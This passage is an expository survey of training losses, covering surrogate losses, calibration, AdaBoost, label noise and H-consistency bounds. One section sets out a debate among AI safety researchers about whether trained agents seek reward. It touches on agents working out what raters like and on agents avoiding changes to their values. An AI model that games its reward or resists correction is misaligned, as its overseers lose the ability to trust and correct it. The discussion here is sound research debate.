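which is lowest at d = 0.5. The model predicts that the first road is faster and wastes a minute a day on average, however much data it has. Near the minimum, the slope depends on how often each road is faster and not on by how much. Spreading each of the two outcomes over a narrow range, to make the costs continuous, wouldn't change the answer. So a loss designed around the user's costs can lose to one that ignores them, on exactly the measure that the user cares about.

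For cases where SPO+ works, *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Liu and Grigas, 2021) proves bounds that convert excess SPO+ risk into excess SPO risk, much as Bartlett and colleagues did for classification. The first results apply when the possible decisions form a shape with flat sides, as in choosing a route. The guarantees are much stronger when the shape is smoothly rounded, as in choosing investments under a limit on their combined variance.

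### Costs that are unknown or differ between users

All these methods assume that the developer knows the costs during training, which is often false in medicine. Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* points out that a treatment recommendation should reflect the preferences of patients, relatives, doctors, insurers, hospital systems and taxpayers, and that nobody knows these preferences at the start of each case.

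A developer who knows the costs only roughly can spread the weight of the scoring rule over the plausible thresholds, as Buja and colleagues recommend. This protects against a wrong guess, but a wider range makes the loss more like an ordinary scoring rule, so tailoring it helps less.

Another option is to average over the possible costs. Suppose each patient has a 10% chance of illness, a false alarm costs 1, and a miss costs 4 for half the patients and 20 for the other half, depending on their circumstances. The average cost of a miss is 12, so leaving a patient unflagged costs 1.2 on average and flagging costs 0.9. A loss that assigns a cost of 12 to every miss would lead the model to flag every patient, which is the best policy if the hospital can never learn which cost applies to whom.

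If the hospital can ask each patient, it should flag only those for whom a miss would cost 20. The average cost then falls to 0.65, which is half of 0.4 plus half of 0.9. Russell's essay argues more generally that people can replace an uncertain objective with its average only when no further evidence about it will arrive. Fixing the cost of a miss in the training loss, however carefully, loses the benefit of asking.

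To use the patient's answer, the hospital needs to know that the chance of illness is 10%. A model trained with hinge loss and a weight of 12 shows only that the chance is above 1/13. If a model trained with weighted log loss fits well, the hospital can undo the weight and recover the probability. A linear model tailored to one threshold may be badly wrong at another. The case for putting costs into the loss is therefore strongest when one user has stable, known costs and a model too simple to get all the probabilities right.

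## Fourth view: the loss is only a means of training and states no goal

On the fourth view, a training loss matters only for how it changes a model. Developers should choose whichever loss produces the best model, and nobody should read its formula as a description of what anyone wants. *Generalization in Deep Learning*, part of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, takes a mild version of this position, describing optimization as "merely a means to an end", where the end is accurate predictions on new examples.

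The first view also treats the loss as a means, but it requires the loss to have the right minimum, because its guarantees apply to models that come close to that minimum. On the fourth view, the minimum may not matter much, since training may never get near it.

### The gradient for a confident mistake

Gradient descent uses only the slope of a loss, so two losses with the same minimum can train a network very differently. For example, predicting the true probabilities minimizes both expected squared error and expected log loss, but the two losses have very different slopes when the network is confidently wrong.

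Let t be 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one. As before, the network converts its score f into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(-f)). This function is called a sigmoid, and its slope is p(1 - p). Half the squared error, ½(p - t)², has slope p - t with respect to p. Multiplying by the slope of the sigmoid gives the slope with respect to the score:

(p - t) · p(1 - p).

Log loss has slope (p - t)/(p(1 - p)) with respect to p. Multiplying by p(1 - p) cancels the denominator and leaves

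p - t.

The table gives both slopes for a patient who is sick.

| Probability given to illness | Half squared error | Log loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | -0.125 | -0.5 | 4 |
| 0.1 | -0.081 | -0.9 | 11 |
| 0.01 | -0.0098 | -0.99 | 101 |
| 0.001 | -0.0010 | -0.999 | 1,001 |

Under squared error, the slope is steepest at p = 1/3. Below that, worse mistakes change the network less, whereas under log loss the worst mistakes change it most.

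A developer could write p - t directly into the training algorithm, without a logarithm, and the network would learn the same way. On the fourth view, the logarithm is a convenient way to derive a useful update. The cancellation also depends on the sigmoid, and log loss would give a different update with another output function, so its value for training depends on the network.

### Two early tests of training speed

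Solla, Levin and Fleisher (1988), in *Accelerated Learning in Layered Neural Networks*, compared squared error with relative entropy to test whether the choice of loss affects training speed. Relative entropy is the same as log loss when every target is 0 or 1. Like Baum and Wilczek, they thought a logarithmic loss was natural for outputs that represent probabilities, but they wrote that nobody could tell in advance whether it would improve gradient descent.

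The inputs were strings of ten binary digits, and the network had to tell whether a string contained two or three separate blocks of 1s. (The string 0110011100 contains two.) There are 792 such strings, and Solla and colleagues trained on 100 of them. Each unit in the network's middle layer received between two and six neighboring digits. The table shows the average number of passes through the training set in successful runs, and the percentage of new strings that the trained networks classified correctly.

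| Digits per unit | Passes, squared error | Passes, relative entropy | New strings correct, squared error | New strings correct, relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 339 | 84 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 1,995 | 593 | 95% | 91% |
| 4 | 2,077 | 269 | 90% | 81% |
| 5 | 2,161 | 225 | 73% | 74% |
| 6 | 2,147 | 189 | 68% | 68% |

Training with relative entropy was three to eleven times faster, but the resulting networks were no better on new strings. The speedup was also less consistent than it appears in the table, which leaves out runs that got stuck. With those runs included, the average training times for two digits per unit were almost identical, at 1,447 and 1,445 passes. Solla and colleagues attributed the speedup to relative entropy's steeper slopes and left open whether relative entropy was the better choice in general.

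Watrous (1992) questioned this explanation in *A Comparison between Squared Error and Relative Entropy Metrics*. A steeper loss may just be a loss on a larger scale. If one loss were exactly five times another, dividing its step size by five would make training identical. Watrous found that the best fixed step size was 1.0 for squared error and 0.2 for relative entropy. Solla and colleagues had used 0.25 and 0.125, so their step size was much closer to the best value for relative entropy than for squared error.

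To remove this problem, Watrous repeated the comparison with a quasi-Newton method, which estimates the curvature of the loss and searches for a good step size at every iteration. Squared error now gave higher average accuracy on the training strings in all five versions of the network. The largest difference on new strings was in the version with two digits per unit, where squared error averaged 65.3% correct and relative entropy 56.3%. In that version, squared error also finished sooner, after an average of 492 iterations compared with 770 for relative entropy. In the other versions, the differences on new strings were small and did not consistently favor either loss. However, relative entropy reached its target loss in 4 of 100 runs, each time in under 60 iterations, while squared error never reached its own target.

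Both experiments used tiny networks on one artificial task, so neither can establish which loss is better. Together they show that a loss's advantage can depend on the optimizer, as the fourth view would predict. Still, scale can't explain the whole difference between the two losses. The ratio of their slopes goes from 4 when the network's output is midway between the two targets to over 1,000 when it is badly wrong, and no single step size can compensate for that. Watrous thought that relative entropy's heavier penalty for extreme errors might explain the remaining differences better than steepness does.

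### AdaBoost came before its loss

AdaBoost is now a standard example of an algorithm that minimizes exponential loss, but its designers didn't derive it from that loss. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2000), in *Additive Logistic Regression*, trace its history to Schapire's 1990 theorem about weak learners, algorithms whose classifiers are reliably a little better than a coin flip. Schapire showed how to improve any weak learner by training two more classifiers and taking a majority vote of the three. The second classifier trains on a sample in which the first misclassifies half the examples, and the third trains on examples where the first two disagree. Freund and Schapire later developed this idea into AdaBoost, which trains a long sequence of classifiers and reweights the examples after each one.

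Suppose that ten patients start with a weight of 0.1 each and the first classifier misdiagnoses two of them, for a weighted error of 0.2. AdaBoost multiplies the weights of those two patients by (1 - 0.2)/0.2 = 4 and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. The two patients now carry half the total weight. On the reweighted data the first classifier is no better than a coin flip, so the next classifier has to differ from it to beat chance. In the final vote, the first classifier gets a coefficient of ln 4, the logarithm of the factor applied to the two patients' weights.

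Nothing in this procedure mentions exponential loss. To find the connection, Friedman and colleagues asked what happens to the average exponential loss, e^(-m), when the algorithm adds a classifier with coefficient c. In the example, eight patients have margin c and two have margin -c, so the average loss is

0.8e^(-c) + 0.2e^c.

This is lowest at c = ½ ln 4, where the average falls from 1 to 0.8. The coefficient is half of AdaBoost's, but halving every coefficient doesn't change the outcome of any vote. The loss is now 2 for each misdiagnosed patient and ½ for each of the others, the same 4-to-1 ratio as AdaBoost's new weights. AdaBoost therefore weights each patient in proportion to that patient's exponential loss.

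Friedman and colleagues credit parts of this derivation to Breiman in 1997 and to Schapire and Singer in 1998. Schapire and Singer's argument that exponential loss is an upper bound on the number of errors therefore justified an algorithm that already existed. After deriving the loss, Friedman and colleagues wrote that its only justification so far was that it had a sensible minimum over the whole population and performed well on real data. They also designed LogitBoost, a version that minimizes logistic loss instead, and got nearly identical results.

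Wyner (2003), in *On Boosting and the Exponential Loss*, suggests that boosting's success may have nothing to do with exponential loss "or indeed any optimization at all". Wyner proves that any sequence of classifiers can be combined so that the average exponential loss is exactly 1, and presents a boosting algorithm that performs like AdaBoost while the loss stays constant. In the example of the ten patients, setting c = ln 4 instead of half that changes the vote but leaves the average loss at 0.8/4 + 0.2 × 4 = 1, the same as before the algorithm added the classifier.

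Buja and colleagues' conclusion that boosting most likely succeeds in spite of its loss also supports this view. They call surrogate losses "just estimation devices" when the goal is classification, and they see no advantage for exponential loss over log loss in linear models.

Identifying the loss was still useful. It gave Friedman and colleagues the formula that Buja and colleagues later used to convert boosted scores into probabilities. That formula would be hard to guess from the reweighting procedure. So even a loss that the designers never chose can show how to interpret a trained model's output.

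### Deep networks lost convexity but kept the losses

Cortes and Vapnik chose hinge loss because it made their problem convex, but the problem is convex only if the score is linear in the weights. In a network with several layers, the weights of one layer multiply the outputs of another, so a convex loss on the score is no longer convex in the weights.

A model with two weights, u and v, is enough to show this. Its score is u · v · x, and its only training example has x = 1 and y = +1. With logistic loss, the weights (2, 2) and (-2, -2) both give a score of 4 and a loss of 0.02. Halfway between them, at (0, 0), the loss is 0.69, so the graph rises between two low points. Gradient descent that starts at (0, 0) never moves, because changing either weight alone leaves the product at zero. Hinge loss has the same problem, with losses of 0, 1 and 0 at the three points.

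*Optimization for Training Deep Models* notes that machine learning traditionally avoided such difficulties by designing objectives and constraints to be convex, and that neural networks make this impossible. Developers still train these networks with cross-entropy. Convexity in the weights can't be the reason, since no loss provides it in a deep network, but the gradient argument still applies. It also counts against the sigmoid loss, the smooth but non-convex version of the error count, because that loss is nearly flat for confident mistakes.

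Deep networks may also finish training far from any minimum. The same chapter describes an image-recognition network whose gradient grew throughout training, even as its error rate on held-out images fell to a low level. The gradient of a smooth loss is zero at a minimum, so this network was not converging to one.

Developers often stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. In early stopping, they monitor performance on held-out examples and stop when it no longer improves, often while the slope of the training loss is still steep. If they monitor the error rate, they are using cross-entropy as a means of reducing errors. But early stopping also makes sense if the goal is low cross-entropy on new patients, because that too gets worse once a network begins to memorize its training set. Early stopping therefore supports the fourth view only when the measure used for stopping differs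 from the training loss.

The chapter also explains why a surrogate can teach a network more than the error count could. The error rate on new examples often keeps falling long after the network has stopped making training errors, because log loss continues to push the classes apart. But the chapter also recommends log loss because a network that estimates the probabilities well can choose the class with the fewest expected errors. That reason depends on where the loss has its minimum and belongs to the first two views.

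### Turner's argument about reward

A more radical version of the fourth view comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to high reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner (2022) rejects the usual textbook description of reward as the quantity that the agent tries to maximize. Turner argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and that a similar lesson applies to losses because they also work by reshaping the network.

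Turner argues that trained agents will probably not care about reward primarily or for its own sake. Turner also argues that a reward function does not specify how good different outcomes are, so designers should think of it as a schedule of reinforcement.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts trash in a can. The reward strengthens the computations that led to that action, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. Later the robot learns that the button causes these changes. Turner sees no reason why it would then try to press the button, since training has strengthened its decisions about trash, not about the button. Similarly, we don't expect the robot to end up wanting blue walls, even if the room had them every time it was rewarded.

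Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably find the behavior with the highest possible reward. Turner replies that the proofs depend on conditions that real agents don't meet, such as trying every action. A person, for example, can avoid addiction to a drug by never taking it, however rewarding it would be.

Turner also considers the objection that training selects for agents that get high reward. He answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue genetic fitness as a goal. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

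An X-ray classifier makes no plans, so Turner's first claim doesn't apply to it, but the point about red objects does. In the pneumonia networks of Zech and colleagues, selecting for low cross-entropy also selected for recognizing the hospital, and the formula for cross-entropy doesn't show this.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give another reason not to read a reward function literally. They argue that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what people believe will help them get it. For example, a designer might reward the robot for approaching the trash can only because that helps it learn to put trash inside. Someone who read the reward function literally would conclude that the designer values the approach itself. The argument supports the conclusion that a reward function can be good evidence of what its designer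 wants without being an accurate statement of it. This is a weaker conclusion than Turner's, because it still assumes that reward functions partly reflect human goals.

### What selection for low loss can predict

Several AI safety researchers replied in the comments on Turner's essay. Paul Christiano argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever leads to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favor it over time. He thought an agent would keep the goal of completing the task only if task completion and reward matched perfectly in practice, which he considered an extremely strong condition. As an example, Lukas Finnveden said that an AI trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like.

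Steven Byrnes answered that an agent might come to value the task early in training, while reward and task completion still go together, and then avoid situations that would change its values. Wei Dai suggested that a curious agent might consider trying to increase its reward, and that training would then strengthen this idea because acting on it would raise the reward. Quintin Pope objected that the algorithm can't strengthen an idea based on reward the agent hasn't yet received. If the agent never acts on the idea, there is no gradient in its favor.

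This disagreement depends partly on the type of algorithm. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to methods that adjust an agent's behavior directly, without a model of the world. Turner also wrote in the essay that starting from a pretrained language model changes the situation in ways he hadn't yet analyzed. Such a model has already been trained on text about rewards, so further training could strengthen thoughts about reward that a robot starting from scratch would not have.

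Richard Ngo's reply is more relevant to ordinary losses. Ngo wrote that people don't need to know exactly how rewards shape a network to expect that rewarding an agent for lying will make it less honest. Turner agreed with this common-sense claim. So people can still criticize a reward function for the behavior it favors, even if no trained agent adopts that function as a goal.

The later essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* extends the idea of selection by pointing out that several rival predictions about advanced AI have the same justification. An AI that wants reward, one with a collection of context-dependent habits, and one with an almost arbitrary long-term goal could all behave in ways that training favors. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that needs no unnecessary reasoning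 about means, but adds that other motivations share these advantages. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, warns that nearly identical behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes in use, depending on what motivated it, and that the behavioral selection model leaves out how an AI's motivations might change when it reflects on them.

For a classifier, we can calculate part of what selection favors from the update itself. If a fraction η of patients with the same X-ray are sick, the log loss slope p - t averages p - η across them. This average is zero only when p equals the true probability η, as it must be for a strictly proper loss. A developer who wrote p - t into the algorithm without thinking about a loss would still be training the network to output probabilities. The strongest form of the fourth view is therefore wrong about outputs,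 because the updates themselves favor a particular answer for each kind of patient.

The calculation doesn't determine how the network reaches that answer. A network that relies partly on recognizing the hospital can have the same loss on the training population as one that uses only the lungs.

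## Does minimizing the surrogate still minimize errors when the model is limited?

The first view's guarantee compares a model with the best of all possible functions, but a restricted family may contain nothing close to that function. If the family contains a good classifier and minimizing the surrogate selects a bad one, we can't justify the surrogate by its effect on errors. Such a case doesn't undermine the fourth view, which never relied on the minimum of the loss.

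### A line that gets 98% of the points wrong

Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, construct data on which this happens. With 1,000 patients and one test result, x, their construction could look like this:

| Patients | Test result x | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 490 | 0.01 | Sick |
| 490 | -0.01 | Healthy |
| 10 | -1 | Sick |
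| 10 | 1 | Healthy |

The model is a straight line with score w · x + b. Any line with b = 0 and a positive slope classifies the first 980 patients correctly and errs on the other 20. That is an error rate of 2%, and no line does better. The data are symmetric, so b = 0 is also the best choice for hinge loss, and the average loss is

0.98 max(0, 1 - 0.01w) + 0.02 max(0, 1 + w).

| Slope w | Average hinge loss | Error rate |
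|---|---|---|
| -1 | 0.990 | 98% |
| 1 | 1.010 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.102 | 2% |
| 100 | 2.020 | 2% |

Between w = -1 and w = 100, the average loss is 1 + 0.0102w, so it is lowest at w = -1. At that value, the line misdiagnoses all 980 patients near zero, whereas calling everyone sick would have been wrong only half the time.

A line's scores grow in proportion to x, so the 20 distant patients have scores 100 times as large as the others. Starting from w = 0, a small change in slope therefore affects their losses 100 times as much. A slightly positive slope helps the near patients by 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098 per unit of slope and hurts the distant ones by 0.02. The comparison is the same for every smooth convex loss that decreases at zero, because all the margins are zero at w = 0 and the loss has the same derivative for every patient. On these data the best slope is about -1.12 for logistic loss, -0.71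 for exponential loss and -0.51 for squared loss, and all three lines misclassify 98% of the patients.

Ben-David and colleagues prove that for any convex loss and any error rate above zero, there are data that some line classifies with at most that error rate, while the line that minimizes the loss gets almost everything wrong. This doesn't contradict classification calibration, which concerns functions that can choose a score for each x separately. Such a function could classify all 1,000 patients correctly.

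With one feature, a computer can find the best line by trying every threshold in both directions and counting errors, so computational difficulty is not a reason to use the surrogate in this case. Counting the hinge solution's training errors would also reveal the problem, and reversing every answer would reduce the error rate to 2%.

### What hinge loss guarantees when there is a margin

The example works because most patients lie so close to the boundary. If their test results were 0.03 and -0.03, they would outweigh the distant patients (0.98 × 0.03 is 0.0294). Minimizing hinge loss would then give a slope of about 33 and an error rate of 2%.

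Ben-David and colleagues turn this observation into a guarantee. Suppose that every input lies within distance 1 of the origin. Suppose also that some linear classifier puts all but a fraction ν of the examples on the correct side of its boundary and at least a distance M away from it. The classifier that minimizes hinge loss then has an error rate below

(1/M + 1) · ν.

We can scale the good classifier's weights so that a distance of M corresponds to a margin of 1. If the boundary passes through the origin, the classifier's scores then lie between -1/M and 1/M, so its hinge loss is at most 1 + 1/M on the fraction ν and zero on everything else. The minimizer's error rate is at most its average hinge loss, which is at most this classifier's average hinge loss.

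With M = 0.1 and ν = 0.1%, the formula guarantees an error rate below 1.1%. In the 98% example, M is 0.01 and ν is 2%, so the formula gives 202%, which guarantees nothing.

The guarantee for hinge loss is within a factor of two of the best possible for any convex loss. Ben-David and colleagues show that for every convex loss there are data on which the minimizer's error rate is at least the smaller of 50% and half of (1/M + 1) · ν. For squared loss and squared hinge loss, the worst-case error rate grows with the square of 1/M, and for exponential loss it grows exponentially. Suppose M is 0.05 and only one example in a million falls short of the margin. Minimizing hinge loss then gives fewer than 21 errors per million, while minimizing exponential loss can give an error rate of 12.5% or more.

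These results favor hinge loss for a linear model when all you know is that a good margin exists and you want protection against the worst-case data. They don't show that hinge loss does better on typical data. The worst-case lower bounds for logistic loss and hinge loss grow with 1/M in the same way, so the results give little reason to prefer one over the other. Ben-David and colleagues also caution that with few features, squared loss may need less data to get close to its own minimum, which could offset its weaker guarantee.

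### Random label noise

The 20 distant patients follow a consistent pattern that contradicts the rest of the data. Random mistakes in the labels can do similar damage. *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2009) proves this for boosting algorithms such as AdaBoost and LogitBoost, which build a weighted vote of simple classifiers by reducing a convex loss that falls to zero as the margin grows.

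Their data set has four examples, all positive, with two features. One simple classifier outputs the first feature, x₁, and the other outputs the second, x₂, so the weighted vote is a linear function of the features. A vote that uses only x₁ is right on all four examples. Long and Servedio then flip each label with some fixed probability below one half. For any such probability and any loss of this kind, they show how to place the examples so that the vote with the lowest expected loss misclassifies two of the four.

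The table shows this calculation for logistic loss when noise flips 10% of the labels. The best weights are about 2.3 on x₁ and 18.8 on x₂.

| Example (x₁, x₂) | Copies | Score using x₁ alone | Score with the lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2.32 |
| (0.01, -0.01) | 2 | 0.01 | -0.16 |
| (0.01, 0.05) | 1 | 0.01 | 0.96 |

A large weight on x₁ would increase the loss, because the first example has the wrong label one time in ten and a large score makes the loss large when that happens. At a weight of 2.3, x₁ adds only 0.02 to the scores of the other three examples, so x₂ determines which side they fall on. The last example's value of x₂ is five times the size of the others', so it has more influence on the weight of x₂ than both copies of (0.01, -0.01) together, and those two end up on the wrong side.

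Long and Servedio prove that the error rate still reaches one half, or comes arbitrarily close to it, even if we stop training early or limit the total size of the weights.

If the function were unrestricted, the best score under logistic loss would be ln 9, or about 2.2, for all four examples. No linear function gives these scores. So the family has to contain a function whose scores are close to the ones that minimize the surrogate, as well as the best classifier, which here is the sign of x₁.

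The word "all" in Long and Servedio's title covers only losses that fall to zero. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, point out that a different convex loss can handle random noise at a known rate when there is a margin. It charges a wrong answer (1 - λ) times the size of the score and rewards a right answer with λ times the size of the score. If a fraction e of the labels at some input disagree with the classifier's answer, the expected loss there is

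(e - λ) · |score|.

Setting λ to the noise rate makes the expected loss zero wherever the classifier agrees with the true rule and positive wherever they disagree. A score of zero everywhere also has zero loss, so the method must exclude it. The correction works because every label is equally likely to be flipped.

Under Massart noise, the probability that a label is flipped can vary from input to input in an unknown way, up to a maximum of η. The true rule is still the best classifier, because at every input the label is more likely to be right than wrong. But Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that for any decreasing convex loss, there are data with margin γ on which the minimizer misclassifies at least η/(8γ) of the examples, up to a ceiling of one half. With at most 1% noise, the error rate can be 12.5% at a margin of 0.01 and 50%, no better than guessing, at a margin of 0.0025.

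They also give an algorithm that still uses a convex loss. After minimizing the loss, it uses the resulting classifier only on inputs whose scores are large enough, and it chooses the cutoff by counting errors. It then trains again on the remaining inputs and repeats. The final classifier is a list of linear rules, each with its own region, and its error rate is at most slightly above η. The surrogate is still useful as one step of this procedure, even though minimizing it once over all the data can fail badly. This fits the first view of what a surrogate is for, but not the assumption that a low surrogate loss is enough.

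### Bounds for a particular family of models

A more direct response is to prove guarantees for the family of models that an algorithm uses, usually written H. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) describes how this work developed. In 2013 Long and Servedio argued that consistency within H is more useful than consistency over all functions. In their experiments, some losses that were consistent only within H did significantly better than a loss that was consistent over all functions. Both kinds of consistency describe what happens in the limit and don't apply to a model that only comes close to the minimum. In 2022 Awasthi, Mao, Mohri and Zhong introduced H-consistency bounds, which do apply to such a model.

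Such a bound has the form

E + G₀₁ ≤ Γ(S + G).

E is the model's error rate minus the lowest error rate in the family, and S is its surrogate risk minus the lowest surrogate risk in the family. Γ is an increasing function that depends on the loss and the family. The remaining terms, G₀₁ for the error count and G for the surrogate, are minimizability gaps. Each gap is the extra risk from having to use one model for all inputs. It equals the lowest risk that a single member of the family can achieve over the whole population, minus the average risk from using the best member separately at each input.

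Lines with no limit on their weights have large gaps on the data for the 1,000 patients. A different line for each patient could bring every hinge loss to zero, while the best single line has an average of 0.990, so G is 0.990. Similarly, G₀₁ is 0.02. The hinge minimizer has S = 0 and E = 0.96, and Γ(t) = t for hinge loss in this family, so the bound states that

0.96 + 0.02 ≤ 0 + 0.990.

This bound is true but unhelpful, because its right-hand side consists entirely of the gap. Any bound for lines that holds on all data must include the gap, because here the surrogate risk is as low as any line can make it, yet the error rate is still 96 percentage points above the best.

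For other families, the new bounds can be much more informative than the old guarantee. Suppose the score has the form a·x + b·x³, with both coefficients between -10 and 10. On the same patients, 9x - 10x³ has the lowest average hinge loss, 0.892, and makes no errors. The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues compares that loss with the zero loss of an unrestricted function, so it guarantees only that the error rate is at most about 89%.

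The H-consistency argument accounts for the limit on the coefficients. No model in the family can give the patients at 0.01 a score above about 0.1, so their hinge loss can't go below 0.9. The lowest losses achievable for each patient separately average 0.882, which leaves a gap of only 0.0098. A wrong answer raises a patient's loss at least 0.1 above that patient's minimum, so the error rate is at most 0.0098/0.1, or 9.8%.

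The model family also changes Γ. For linear models whose constant term b has absolute value at most B, Zhong finds that the hinge bound keeps its simple form when B is at least 1, but that its right-hand side doubles when B is 1/2. At x = 0 the score equals b, so if B is below 1, the model can't reach the margin of 1 needed for zero hinge loss.

Zhong proves that Γ can't be improved for bounds that must hold on all data. But he says we "cannot hope to estimate or minimize" the gap, because it depends on the unknown population. A hospital could therefore use these bounds to compare losses in theory but would have trouble computing a guarantee for its own classifier.

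### The square-root rate of smooth losses

When the gaps are zero, the function Γ converts the surrogate excess into a guaranteed limit on excess errors. For hinge loss, halving the surrogate excess halves this limit. For smooth losses such as logistic loss, Γ grows like a square root near zero, so the surrogate excess must fall to a quarter to halve the limit. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) shows that this square-root rate holds generally for smooth losses under mild conditions, including curvature at a margin of zero.

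The slow rate comes from near-ties. If 51% of the patients with some X-ray are sick, the answer "healthy" adds 2 percentage points to the error rate on those patients. With hinge loss, that answer adds at least 0.02 to the expected loss. With logistic loss, it can add as little as 0.0002, because the best score is close to zero and the expected loss is nearly flat around it, so an algorithm can nearly minimize the loss and still give the wrong answer.

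In *Linear-Core Surrogates*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) propose losses that are smooth but avoid this rate. Their logistic version is a straight line with slope -1 for margins between -1 and 1, joined to logistic curves on both sides so the slope never jumps. The straight part gives the same linear bound as hinge loss, and the smoothness allows faster optimization. According to Mohri and Zhong, the optimization error after T steps shrinks like 1/T for smooth losses and like 1/√T for hinge loss. Reducing it tenfold would take about 10 times as many steps with a smooth loss and 100 times as many with hinge loss.

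They checked the rates by calculating both kinds of excess exactly for slightly biased coins. The new losses followed the linear rate, and logistic loss followed the square root. When they shrank the straight part almost to nothing, the square-root rate returned. The new loss also beat cross-entropy by 2.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with labels corrupted in a way that depended on the image.

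The proposal doesn't solve the problem of limited models. The theorem assumes that the family can produce any score at any given input, and the bound still includes the gaps. On the 1,000 patients, minimizing a linear-core loss would produce a line with a negative slope, as with the other losses, because it is convex and decreases at zero.

Ávila Pires and Szepesvári (2016) point out in *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions* that a slower rate in the bound does not necessarily mean slower learning, because some surrogate risks approach their minimum faster than others as the amount of data grows.

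### Targets that are harder than two-class errors

With more than two classes, minimizing some natural versions of hinge loss can fail to minimize errors, even when the algorithm can choose any function. A multiclass model gives each class k a score s_k and predicts the class with the highest score. If the true class is y, each wrong class k contributes max(0, 1 + s_k - s_y), so the loss is zero only if the true class's score exceeds every other score by at least 1. Weston and Watkins add up these contributions, while Crammer and Singer use only the largest one. With two classes, both are ordinary hinge loss applied to the difference between the scores.

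Suppose that patients with a certain X-ray have pneumonia with probability 40%, heart failure with probability 35%, and a blood clot in the lung with probability 25%. The classifier should answer "pneumonia". Under Crammer and Singer's loss, equal scores for all three give an expected loss of 1. Raising the score for pneumonia by an amount a, up to 1, changes this to

0.4(1 - a) + 0.6(1 + a) = 1 + 0.2a,

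which is higher. The best scores are therefore all equal and say nothing about the diagnosis. Weston and Watkins's loss is lowest, at 1.75, when pneumonia and heart failure tie at 1 point above the blood clot. Putting pneumonia alone in the lead by 1 point gives 1.8. This loss identifies the least likely diagnosis but not the most likely one.

Ávila Pires and Szepesvári credit Tewari and Bartlett's 2007 paper, among others, with showing that these losses are not calibrated. They add that Crammer and Singer's loss works when one class has a probability of at least one half. *On Loss Functions and Regret Bounds for Multi-category Classification* (Tan and Zhang, 2021) lists two other multiclass hinge losses that are calibrated, one by Lee, Lin and Wahba and one by Duchi and colleagues. Multiclass cross-entropy is also calibrated, because the scores that minimize it rank the classes by probability.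 The failures are therefore specific to certain multiclass extensions of hinge loss.

Guarantees are harder to obtain when the model must also withstand tampering. The adversarial zero-one loss counts an answer as wrong if someone could make it wrong by changing the input slightly. The usual surrogate is a convex loss evaluated at the worst such change, and Zhong proves that, under mild conditions, no surrogate of this kind has a useful H-consistency bound. The problem arises when both answers are equally likely. If half the patients with some X-ray are sick, a score of zero minimizes any convex loss. Scores slightly above and below zero on nearly identical images have almost the same loss, but they let someone make the answer wrong for every patient by tampering with the image, whereas always answering "sick" would be wrong for only half of them. Zhong does obtain bounds for a nonconvex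 loss that levels off at 1 for wrong answers.

For some measures of ranking, no convex surrogate works. In 2012 Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari proved this for average precision and expected reciprocal rank, which score search results and give more credit for relevant pages near the top. They also proved it for pairwise disagreement, which counts the pairs that a ranking puts in the wrong order.

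A simple case shows the difficulty with pairwise disagreement. Suppose that a third of users prefer page A to B, a third prefer B to C, and a third prefer C to A. The rankings ABC, BCA and CAB each disagree with one group, while the ranking CBA disagrees with two. If some set of scores minimizes a convex loss that treats the pages alike, then rotating those scores among the three pages also minimizes it. Because the loss is convex, the average of the three rotations is a minimizer too, and it gives every page the same score. A tiny change to equal scores can produce any ranking, including CBA, while leaving the loss almost at its minimum.

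### Very flexible models

Defenders of the first view can reply, with good support, that these two-class examples depend on rigid models, whereas people now train networks flexible enough to approximate almost any function. Without a limit on its coefficients, the cubic family contains 101x - 102x³, which gives all 1,000 patients a margin of at least 1. The lowest hinge loss is then zero, and the original guarantee ensures that any classifier reaching it makes no errors.

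In *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023) reach a similar conclusion about label noise. They extend Long and Servedio's result and trace the failure to linear separators, not to the loss or the algorithm. Long and Servedio had explained in much the same way why their theorem doesn't contradict earlier proofs that boosting is consistent. A linear vote must choose between many errors with small losses and a few with large losses, while an unrestricted function can keep the loss on every error equally small by giving all its answers the same low confidence. *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (2024) notes that the minimizability gaps disappear when the problem is realizable, meaning some member of the family fits it perfectly.

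But using a deep network for flexibility makes the training problem nonconvex. Even if the network can represent a function close to the unrestricted minimum, no general theorem guarantees that gradient descent will find it. The first view therefore depends on the experience that training usually works.

The guarantee also applies to the loss over the whole population, not the training loss, which a flexible network can bring close to zero by memorizing noisy labels. Held-out patients give an unbiased estimate of the surrogate risk, but not of the lowest risk that any function could achieve. If the average held-out log loss is 0.4, the hospital can't tell whether the network is near the minimum on a hard problem or far from it on an easy one. The held-out loss is enough on its own only when it is low, because it then directly limits the error rate.

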